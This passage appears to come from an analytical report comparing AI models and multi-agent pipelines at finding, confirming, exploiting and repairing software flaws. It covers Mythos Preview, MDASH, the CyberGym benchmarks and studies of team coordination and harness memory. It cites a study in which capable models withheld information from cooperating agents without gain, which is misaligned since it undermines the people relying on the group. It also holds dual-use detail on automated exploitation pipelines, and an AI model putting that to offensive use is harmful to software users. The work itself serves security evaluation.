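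XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on web applications with known flaws (Ziegler, 2026, *Mythos for Offensive Security*). A system succeeded only if it proved within 80 actions that it could exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. For example, if Opus missed 40 flaws both with and without the source code, Mythos would miss about 23 without it and 18 with it.

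Mythos Preview's advantage shrank when Ziegler compared the models by cost. Anthropic had indicated that it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and another model given more time could be more accurate for the same money. Letting GPT-5.5 work for as long as it needed was often the better choice. But GPT-5.5 was also a frontier model, so this result supports choosing among strong models.

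Ziegler also found one task on which a cheaper model did better. When judging whether a script was safe to run on a customer's website, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. XBOW had tuned the instructions for Haiku, so the comparison is unfair to the other two, but the designer of a composed system can tune a component for its task the same way.

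### curl and Firefox

curl is a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and its maintainers had checked it with AI tools long before Mythos. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote about the Mythos scan on the blog where he also published *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The scan covered 178,000 lines and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, including perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better, though he noted that the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find.

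The research organisation Epoch AI suggested in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos could have found. If so, Mythos was no better than those tools at finding flaws in this code, although many flaws remained. Stenberg expected curl to pass 30 published vulnerabilities for the year by the end of June, and by November the team had confirmed 81. Some may have been in newer code, but the Mythos scan probably missed dozens. Fort says AISLE's system found six of the vulnerabilities that came to light after the scan, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

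A later scan by Anthropic had a similar outcome. In November 2026, Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the company's scanning service had sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. So 91% of the reports described real defects, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. The second figure is low partly because curl had raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

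By contrast, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model found 271 of the security bugs fixed in a single Firefox release. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla attributes the rise in fixes to both better models and a better harness. It built a pipeline on top of its fuzzing systems and ran it first with Opus 4.6, which found many previously unknown flaws, before switching to Mythos. Going by Mozilla's breakdown of the flaws fixed in April, Mythos found roughly 310 and other models in the same pipeline found about 37. This heavily favours Mythos, but Mozilla does not report how much it ran each model. As Epoch AI points out, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners' searches,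 so more searching could explain part of the rise.

The two projects also differ in ways that have little to do with the model. A browser is far more complex than curl and gives attackers many more ways in. Mozilla's engineers tuned their pipeline to their own code over months, while an outsider ran one scan of curl and sent a report. The contrast is therefore partly between a well-developed composed system and a simple one that use the same model.

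### How far the pipelines caught up at each stage

When a flaw is visible within one file, a pipeline doesn't need a strong model to decide where to look, because small models are cheap enough to run on every file. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) uses small models mainly to rank code, in a single pass on ordinary graphics cards. Neither approach is yet adequate for finding flaws that depend on how distant parts of a program interact. Several of Mozilla's bugs are of this kind, and nano-analyzer examines one file at a time, with only a text search to connect it to the rest of the program.

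Small models match Mythos Preview at spotting familiar memory errors but fall behind on subtle ones such as the one in OpenBSD. Larger models just below the frontier, including the open-weight GLM 5.1, can find old and previously unknown flaws in well-tested software when they have a good workflow. FreeBSD credited AISLE and Anthropic with three security advisories each around April 2026, by AISLE's count, but AISLE's product uses a range of models that has included Anthropic's. No one has run Mythos and a system of weaker models on the same unexplored code with the same budget, so the size of any remaining gap in discovery is unknown.

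Confirming a flaw depends more on the verifier than on the model. Both small-model pipelines and Mythos Preview can use a crash detector to check for memory errors, and GLM 5.1 produced findings that passed one. When no program can confirm a flaw, Mythos Preview has an advantage, since Cloudflare found its reports clearer and quicker to judge. But in XBOW's tests, Mythos Preview rejected some real flaws because the evidence did not exactly meet its criteria.

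There is little evidence on repairs. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that composed systems can repair most planted flaws using models a generation older than Mythos, but it included no single-model agent for comparison. Repair is still difficult with strong models. When Cloudflare let a model write its own repairs, some fixed the bug but broke other code, and Stenberg found that most of the problems in Anthropic's November reports still took human effort to fix.

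Mythos Preview's clear lead was in exploitation. Carlini and colleagues asked it to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits for the browser's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, calls this ability a "step-change". Epoch AI's index of about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend (range 3 to 13 months). However, Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times without producing an exploit that worked from outside the machine.

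Nobody has shown that a pipeline of weaker models can close this gap, but few have tried. Fort asked his small models only to describe how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw, and he never ran their proposals. Provos's workflow stops once it has proved that a flaw exists. According to Carlini and colleagues, an independent company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance.

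## Security benchmarks: Microsoft's MDASH against single models

The systems that searched FreeBSD, curl and Firefox worked on different code, with different budgets and amounts of help. A benchmark removes some of these differences by testing every system on the same flaws. On CyberGym, which Anthropic and other developers use to report their models' security skills, Microsoft's composed system MDASH has scored higher than Mythos. In July 2026 Microsoft put the lead at 12 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, but nearly half of it came from a more generous scoring rule.

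### What CyberGym tests

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, including curl and OpenSSL. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, and the projects had already fixed them. The benchmark covers mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs, because a crash detector can confirm these automatically.

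At level 1, the standard difficulty, an agent receives the code from before the repair, a working copy of the program and a short description of the flaw. It must write an input that crashes the program, and it can submit an input, see the result and try again. In one task, the description included the name of the faulty function in an image-processing program and the requirement that one section of the image file be shorter than 5 bytes. An agent using GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function, found a sample image in the right format and made a malformed version. The program did not crash, so the agent added a byte, and the second version crashed it.

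An input counts as a success if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. An input that crashes both has triggered some other flaw. Wang and colleagues' agents produced 759 inputs that crashed repaired programs, and a few of these revealed previously unknown flaws.

The description more than doubled the share of flaws GPT-4.1 reproduced, from 3.5% at level 0, where the agent receives no description, to 9.4% at level 1. The agent still has to find the flawed code, because the description is usually only about 24 words long and a typical project has about 1,100 files and 390,000 lines of code. Levels 2 and 3 are easier than level 1 because both add a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 also adds the repair itself.

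GPT-5 had the best level 1 result in 2025, scoring 22% on a sample of 300 flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026.

### How MDASH works

MDASH stands for "multi-model agentic scanning harness". Several of its developers came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH as a pipeline with five stages.

In the first stage, MDASH prepares the code by indexing it and studying past changes to work out where an attacker's data could enter the program. Conventional analysis tools trace which functions call which others, because they need far less compute than a language model reading every file.

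In the second stage, more than 100 specialised agents scan the code, each for one narrow kind of flaw. Taesoo Kim, who leads the work, says in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that a model looking for every kind of flaw at once gets distracted, while one looking for something similar to a particular past flaw can concentrate on it. A general agent also runs every time and catches more than half of all the bugs, though these tend to be shallow. When MDASH misses a flaw that someone else finds, the team can turn that flaw and its fix into another specialised agent.

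In the third stage, agents debate each finding. One plays the software's developer and argues that the program is behaving as intended. Another plays an exploit writer and argues that the problem is a security risk. If the agents cannot agree, they vote, and MDASH marks the finding as less certain so that later stages examine it more closely. The debaters can run on different models from the agents that made the finding, which may reduce shared errors.

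The fourth stage merges duplicate reports. In the fifth, an agent writes an input and runs the program on it to prove that the flaw exists, using a crash detector if the type of flaw allows it. This check is much more reliable than the debate, but it works only if an agent can produce a suitable input.

Experts can add knowledge that the models lack. For example, Microsoft wrote a plug-in that builds valid log files for CLFS, a logging component of Windows. Using it, MDASH found 27 of 28 flaws that researchers had reported over five years in old versions of CLFS.

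MDASH also found a flaw spread over six files of the Windows service that sets up encrypted connections. One file copied a record without copying the memory the record pointed to, so two parts of the program held pointers to the same memory and both released it. The best evidence that this was a mistake was another file that handled the same situation correctly. A worker reading one file at a time would miss this kind of flaw. Microsoft says single-model systems missed it, but does not describe testing a strong model with access to all six files.

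### Where the improvement came from

In May 2026 MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym using generally available models. Mythos Preview was second at 83.1% and GPT-5.5 third at 81.8%, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*.

In July Microsoft replaced most of the models in MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a specialist mixture-of-experts model for security that has 137 billion parameters and uses 5 billion at a time. MDASH still used GPT-5.4 for the hardest cases. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), the document that accompanied the model, says the replacement raised MDASH's score from 88.4% to 95.95%.

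That comparison overstates the specialist's contribution. The May score appeared on CyberGym's leaderboard, which counts only reproductions of the known flaw, while the July score counts any crash. MDASH had already scored 96.55% on the any-crash measure in June, before it included the specialist. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports that the June version had a rebuilt pipeline but the same models as in May. The July change of models therefore lowered the any-crash score by 0.6 points, or nine flaws.

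| Version of MDASH | What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May, generally available models | Known flaw | 88.45% |
| June, same models in a rebuilt pipeline | Any crash | 96.55% |
| July, specialist and GPT-5.4 | Any crash | 95.95% |
| July, specialist and GPT-5.4 | Known flaw, any of several inputs | 90.4% |
| July, specialist and GPT-5.4 | Known flaw, one final input | 86.3% |

The specialist's main contribution was lower cost. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, report that the new combination costs half as much as Microsoft's best previous one, which used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3-codex. Halving the cost while finding nine fewer flaws is good evidence that a small specialist can do much of the work in a well-designed pipeline.

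The specialist handles up to 90% of the tasks, but the saving is smaller than that share suggests. This is probably because the tasks left for GPT-5.4 are the most expensive and some of the others had already gone to the inexpensive GPT-5.4 mini. According to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), Microsoft designed the specialist this way to make it cheaper to scan large collections of code.

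### Which stages still failed

The June version of MDASH missed 52 flaws. It missed eight in the scanning stage and 10 in the debate, where the agents rejected real flaws as false alarms. It missed the other 34 in the final stage, when it could not produce an input that triggered the flaw. Many of these programs read complicated formats such as fonts or compressed video, so an input has to be valid enough for the program to accept it and still trigger the flaw.

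Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 missed flaws, adding GPT-5.5 to the earlier stages. MDASH solved 19 of them when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the inputs, 21 when GPT-5.5 did, and 23 when GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security version, did. In one case, the older models had reported only that some cleanup code might release memory the program would still use, and the debaters rejected the finding because they saw no way for the program to release it. GPT-5.5 identified the exact line and the path that led to it, so the debaters could check the finding.

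Microsoft projects that these models would raise the any-crash score to about 98%. But it did not report rerunning the old models, which might also have solved some of the 52 on a second attempt.

The main benefit of the debate is that it removes false alarms. CyberGym cannot measure this because every task contains a real flaw and the score doesn't penalize wrong reports. The best evidence on false alarms is a test on StorageDrive, a small driver that Microsoft uses in job interviews and has never published. MDASH found all 21 planted flaws and reported no false ones. But this was one run on one program, and Microsoft gives no single-model result to compare.

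### Three ways to count a success

Suppose a system is given a description of a flaw in how a program reads an image's width. The system produces two inputs. The first crashes the program because of an unrelated flaw in the colour table, and the second triggers the width flaw. Under the any-crash rule, the first input is enough to succeed. If at least one input has to trigger the width flaw, the system succeeds because the second does. If the system has to submit one final input, it succeeds only if it chooses the second.

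MDASH's score varies by almost 10 points depending on the scoring rule. On about 84 of the 1,507 tasks, MDASH crashed the program but never triggered the known flaw. On about 60 more, at least one of its inputs triggered the known flaw, but its final submission did not count. Microsoft also removed some doubtful crashes from the final-submission score, so that figure may be slightly too low.

The any-crash rule is reasonable for a company searching its own code, since a crash usually reveals a real defect, even if nobody was looking for it. But Microsoft's chart compared its any-crash score with rivals' scores under a different rule. Wang and colleagues' leaderboard counts a task as solved only if the agent reproduces the known flaw. A system may try a task several times and needs to succeed only once.

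The rivals' figures are therefore most comparable with MDASH's 90.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* gives the scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 and describes CyberGym as a test of reproducing known flaws.

| Rival | Score | MDASH's lead, any crash | Lead, known flaw with any input | Lead, known flaw with final input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
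| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 10.35 points | 4.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 12.15 points | 6.6 points | 2.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 12.35 points | 6.8 points | 2.7 points |

The last column probably understates MDASH's lead, because CyberGym introduced the final-submission rule only in July, and a rival that had to choose one input might lose a few points too. With 1,507 tasks, each score has a standard error of a little under 1 point, so a lead of 4.8 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a lead of 0.7 points could easily be.

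MDASH also outperformed its own strongest component. GPT-5.4 alone failed on 21.0% of the tasks, while MDASH with GPT-5.4 and the specialist failed on 9.6%. The composed system beat Mythos 5 even though Mythos 5 was better than any of the system's components. This is some of the strongest evidence for composition in security work. But GPT-5.4 alone was already less than 5 points behind Mythos 5, and, as with Sakana AI's Fugu, the system still needed a leading developer's model.

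The systems also had unequal budgets. MDASH can run more than 100 agents on the same code, and extra attempts raise a CyberGym score even when the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested four harnesses with GPT-4.1 and got similar scores. Together, the four solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Some of MDASH's lead may therefore come from extra attempts, which a single strong model could also make.

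### The specialist without its system

Microsoft also tested MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone in a simple harness. On ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a flaw into a working exploit, it scored zero in all three parts: operating-system kernels, ordinary programs and browsers. GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5%.

Yan points out in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that a model may score zero even after finding and reproducing a flaw, because it cannot complete the exploit. He suggests giving partial credit for each step. Microsoft also trained the specialist to avoid offensive tasks and to be cautious about ambiguous requests, so it may have refused some of the work. The specialist could still carry out some attacks, scoring 31.4% on CVEBench, which tests attacks on web applications.

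Microsoft says the specialist may score higher inside MDASH but gives no ExploitGym result for the whole system. MDASH stops once it has proved that a flaw exists. It was not built to write exploits automatically, which Kim described as his team's next goal. The CyberGym result therefore does not show that composition can close the gap in exploitation, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead.

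### Why critics want to retire level 1

*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that level 1 no longer distinguishes the best systems. Several developers now report scores above 90%, and depthfirst says some of the remaining failures are faults in the test, such as a description that doesn't match the repair or a crash detector that misreports a valid input. The company concludes that a difference between 90% and 95% may come more from adapting to the benchmark than from better security skills.

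Microsoft's own analysis supports this. In May, some of MDASH's inputs failed because they were formatted for the wrong fuzzing program. In 82% of the cases where MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, the description was vague and named no function or file. One described only a buffer overflow that happened when the program found "a tag", which gives little idea of where to look in a large project.

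Microsoft then used the CyberGym results to improve MDASH, partly by making it better at recognising the small programs that projects write for fuzzing. This helps on a benchmark made from OSS-Fuzz flaws but may help less on other code. An earlier article by depthfirst, *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, describes how the company raised its own agent's score to almost 38% with targeted changes. It concludes that working around the constraints of the test was an essential part of the task.

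The more basic objection is that level 1 tests whether an agent can reproduce a flaw when it knows that the flaw exists and roughly what it is. A researcher searching new code knows neither. Wang and colleagues reply that models better at reproducing flaws are also better at finding new ones. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on the benchmark, and when both searched 431 projects without any hints, GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 found 7. But two models are weak evidence for a general relationship, especially near the top of the benchmark's scale.

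Models may also have seen the answers in training. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's scores on flaws made public before and after its training data ended. None of the four models did significantly better on the older flaws, although GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% on them and 5.6% on the newer ones. With only 142 newer flaws, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The same check is impossible for recent models, because every flaw in CyberGym was public by April 2025, before their training data ended.

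### Finding and repairing flaws without a description

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removes the description of the flaw. It has 920 flaws from 139 projects, and an agent has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair the code. The repair must stop the crash without breaking the project's own tests. The agent may find any flaw, but a further check tests whether its repair also fixes the known one. Most runs were limited to $10 and 90 minutes per task.

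| Model working alone | Caused a crash | Also repaired that flaw | Also fixed the known flaw | Repaired the known flaw when given the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% | 85.8% |

GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in about two-thirds of the tasks, but it fixed the known flaw in only about a fifth of them. The any-crash rule therefore makes far more difference when the agent has no description. Opus 4.6 did much better without a spending limit, so the ranking also depends on the budget.

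These results partly fill the gap in the evidence on repairs. Single agents repaired more than 80% of flaws when given an input that caused the crash. Shi and colleagues warn that a small share of successful repairs only added a check where the program crashed, without fixing the underlying mistake, so people still need to review the repairs.

In November 2026 Microsoft announced a second specialist, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which will replace the existing Microsoft model in MDASH for eligible customers from mid-December. It scored 92.3% on CyberGym-E2E at less than 2% of the cost per task of OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra, which scored 91.5%. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), a software directory entry, reports that the two models had unequal reasoning budgets and that Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with the specialist's training data.

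On the remaining 813 tasks, the difference is only six or seven flaws, which could be chance. Leaving out the overlapping tasks was right, but it may not remove the specialist's whole advantage. The benchmark averages more than six flaws per project, so the specialist may have trained on one flaw in a project, then faced another in similar code. Even if its true score is a few points lower, a cheap specialist has come close to a frontier model on a task that includes finding the flaw. This supports using specialist components more directly than the MDASH result does, since GPT-5.4 still handled the hardest cases there.

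### Open-weight models on the same kind of task

Some of this work no longer needs a specialist or an elaborate pipeline. In June 2026, GLM-5.1 had the highest CyberGym score of any open-weight model, 68.7%, according to LLM Stats (2026), a site that tracks model scores. That was about 14 points behind Mythos Preview.

By November the gap was smaller on a related test, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which uses flaws collected after those in CyberGym. An agent has to trigger a flaw without a description in 60 tasks and repair one in another 56. Every model works alone in the same simple harness. Meta's Wonder led with 80.4%, while the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 scored 73.7% and 72.1%. The DeepSeek model cost $0.11 per test, compared with $3.66 for Wonder.

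With so few tasks, a difference of 7 points could be due to chance. The ranking is also a poor guide to ability because Vals AI counts refusals as failures. GPT-6 Astra probably refused many tasks, since it scored only 41.1% and spent about four minutes on each, a third as long as the smaller GPT-6 Sol. The test still shows that an attacker or defender can get strong results on familiar memory errors from one downloadable model and very little structure.

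### A benchmark with room at the top

Differences between models are much larger on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security testing company Irregular. In each challenge, a model has to achieve a goal such as running its own code on current software or hardware. Irregular plants no flaws and prepares no route to the goal, so the model may have to find and exploit a new flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

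| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's predictions of difficulty were only roughly right, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. But the overall improvement is too large to be explained by errors in the difficulty labels. In one challenge, GPT-6 Astra found an unknown memory error in a widely used database program and wrote an exploit that let an attacker on the network run commands on the server. On another Irregular benchmark, which tests multi-stage attacks, average success rose from 27% to 59%.

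On CyberGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within about 2 points of the best single model in Microsoft's comparison, and a successor could have beaten its score by at most 16 points. On FrontierCyber, its successor solved two and a half times as many challenges. Irregular compared only these two models, so it is unknown whether a pipeline like MDASH could have raised GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor's level.

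## Whether the strongest models gain as much from the same structure

Microsoft compared MDASH with Mythos 5 working alone, not with Mythos 5 inside MDASH, so the result doesn't show whether the same structure would have raised the stronger model's score too. Many claims that a composed system has caught up with a frontier model have this weakness.

A complete comparison needs scores for a weak model and a strong model, each working alone and in the same structure, such as a team of agents or a harness with better memory. Suppose the weak model completes 40% of tasks alone and 60% in the structure, while the strong model completes 60% alone.

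| | Alone | In the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40% | 60% |
| Strong model | 60% | not tested |

The weak model with the structure has matched the strong model without it, but we also need the strong model's score with the structure to tell whether the gap between them has closed. If the structure adds 20 points to any model, the strong model reaches 80% and the gap stays at 20 points. If the strong model already does everything the structure adds, it stays at 60% and the weak model has caught up. If the strong model makes better use of the structure, it might reach 90%, and the gap grows to 30 points.

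### Teams that share a fixed budget

*Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured all four scores for many pairs of models. It is the journal version of the study whose early results on financial analysis and planning Kim and Liu summarised. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In decentralised teams, agents debate with each other. Centralised teams have an orchestrator that assigns and checks work. Hybrid teams also have an orchestrator, but their workers can exchange messages.

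The experiment used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on six benchmarks: web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every configuration had the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the amount of computing that a single agent could use alone.

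On average, the teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3%), but results varied widely by task. The best predictor of whether a team would help was the single agent's success rate on the task. Above about 45%, which Kim and colleagues call the capability-saturation threshold, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result.

An example shows why there might be such a threshold. Suppose a team completes 20% of the tasks that a single agent would fail, but coordination problems make it fail 25% of the tasks the agent would complete. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the team gains 18 percentage points and loses 2.5, while if the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the team gains 4 and loses 20. The gains and losses balance when the single agent's success rate is about 44%.

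Kim and colleagues used a statistical model of all 260 configurations to estimate the threshold at which adding agents stops helping. In that model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236b, where b is how many standard deviations the single agent's score is above the average. The effect reaches zero when b is about 0.17, or a single-agent success rate of about 45%.

They report that the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, covering software repair and command-line work. Their table of scores gives 15 correct predictions out of 16 when each single agent is compared with the best of its four teams. This comparison favours the teams, because each score comes from only 20 tasks and the best of four noisy scores is likely to be inflated by luck. When each single agent is compared with the average of its four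 teams instead, the threshold is right in 13 cases.

The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than the 94% suggests. The term that produces the threshold was no longer significant (p = 0.105) after a correction for similarities between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right.

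### Strong models on harder tasks

The threshold depends on a model's score on a particular task, so a strong model can be above it on one task and below it on another. The table shows this for GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

| Task and type of team | GPT-5-nano alone | GPT-5-nano team | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, centralised | 5% | 35% | 65% | 60% |
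| Command-line work, independent | 25% | 30% | 30% | 45% |

On software repair, the weak model gained far more, and the gap between the two models fell from 60 points to 25, but the weak team was still well behind GPT-5 alone. On command-line work, the weak team equalled GPT-5 alone, but GPT-5 gained more from the same kind of team, so the gap widened from 5 points to 15. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the command-line result illustrates how comparing a weak team only with GPT-5 alone can mislead, but it is weak evidence about these two models.

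Newer models also gained on web research, where they had room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% in its best team, and Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%. The fourth premise, that the strong model gains less, is therefore least certain on hard tasks, the ones that call for a frontier model.

Replacing strong components with weak ones lowered scores. Seven mixed teams with an orchestrator averaged 12.6 points lower than teams built entirely from their stronger model. For example, GPT-5 directing GPT-5-nano workers got 19% of the web research questions right, compared with 34% for an all-GPT-5 team.

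A strong model may also gain little because it cooperates poorly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (ICML 2026) tested groups of agents told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing improved their results. Some of the apparent saturation may therefore come from behaviour that designers can change.

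### How errors grow between agents

Kim and colleagues also used the tokens in records of the agents' runs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They call this measure trace-level error amplification and set it at 1 for a single agent.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
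| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |

Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for single agents. That is 1.18 times as often, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that they failed 17 times as often. Centralised teams failed 1.01 times as often as single agents. The likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of team is that an orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer, while nothing checks the independent agents' work.

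Amplification by itself predicts success poorly. Decentralised teams completed slightly more tasks than centralised ones despite higher amplification, and the separate effect of amplification in the statistical model was indistinguishable from zero. Amplification appeared to do more harm on tasks where a single agent already did well. But Kim and colleagues gave each type of team a single amplification figure for all benchmarks, so the analysis cannot show on which tasks errors spread most.

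The full statistical model leaves most of the variation unexplained. In the 2025 preprint by Kim and Liu and their co-authors, which covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, it explained 51.3% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. The published version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, and there the model explains 37.3%, or 41.3% when ability is measured from the AI models' scores as single agents. A simpler model that includes only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the detailed measures of coordination add little.

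The full model still correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing. But for each of three newer models, it wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would be best.

The study's small token budget limits what it can establish about the fourth premise. Each attempt used about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, and teams had to divide a fixed allowance. Anthropic's research system beat a strong single agent while using far more tokens. Kim and colleagues tested whether splitting a small budget among several agents helps, but a developer with a frontier model can also increase the budget or improve the model's memory and tools.

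### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

A better memory greatly improved the performance of one of the strongest models on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by experiment. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. A player that takes twice as many gets a quarter of the credit.

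*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the test's organiser, ARC Prize, reports results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces long histories with summaries (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
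|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the better harness scored more than 35 points higher at every setting. It also cost less at every setting, and GPT-6 Astra worked alone in both harnesses, so neither a larger budget nor extra models explain the gain. This is strong evidence that a frontier model can gain a great deal from its harness.

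Comparisons between models are misleading if they mix the two harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in its own harness, but the two lower scores came from the standard one. With all three models in the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra still leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about 55 points and Opus 5 by about 33.

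GPT-5.6 Sol also gained from the same two changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. In the standard harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters.

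GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points and GPT-6 Astra gained about 36 at the same maximum effort. The comparison is rough because the two companies tested on different sets of games, but it does not suggest that the stronger model benefited less.

### Why memory helps even a very capable model

A more capable model may not need a second agent to point out a mistake, but it cannot recover information that its harness has deleted. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this with tasks in which a model saw a fact early on and needed it later, after the harness had deleted the part of the history that contained it. The low-cost model GPT-6 Luna succeeded in all 200 attempts when it could look the fact up again and in 15 when it could not, which is close to the rate expected from guessing among ten options.

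Lencevicius then changed the ARC-AGI-3 harness one part at a time for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On four games, the model averaged 9% in the standard harness and 72% in the Provider Adapter. It reached 63% with a harness that kept the standard invitation to take notes but summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Most of the gain therefore did not require access to the model's private reasoning.

These figures are imprecise. Lencevicius chose games on which the two harnesses were already known to differ greatly, and counted one run per game in each harness. Two runs of one game in the standard harness scored 58% and 18%. The results still help explain the gap, because they show how much scores can depend on a harness setting unrelated to the model's ability to solve puzzles.

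### The same memory for models of different strength

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the fourth premise directly. Its harness records every observation and action in a file, which an agent can search by writing short programs. The paper compares this harness with a coding agent that had the same tools but no such record.

On ARC-AGI-3, the record raised the average scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 points. Fable 5 was by far the strongest of the three, and its lead over each of the others changed by at most 5.3 points.

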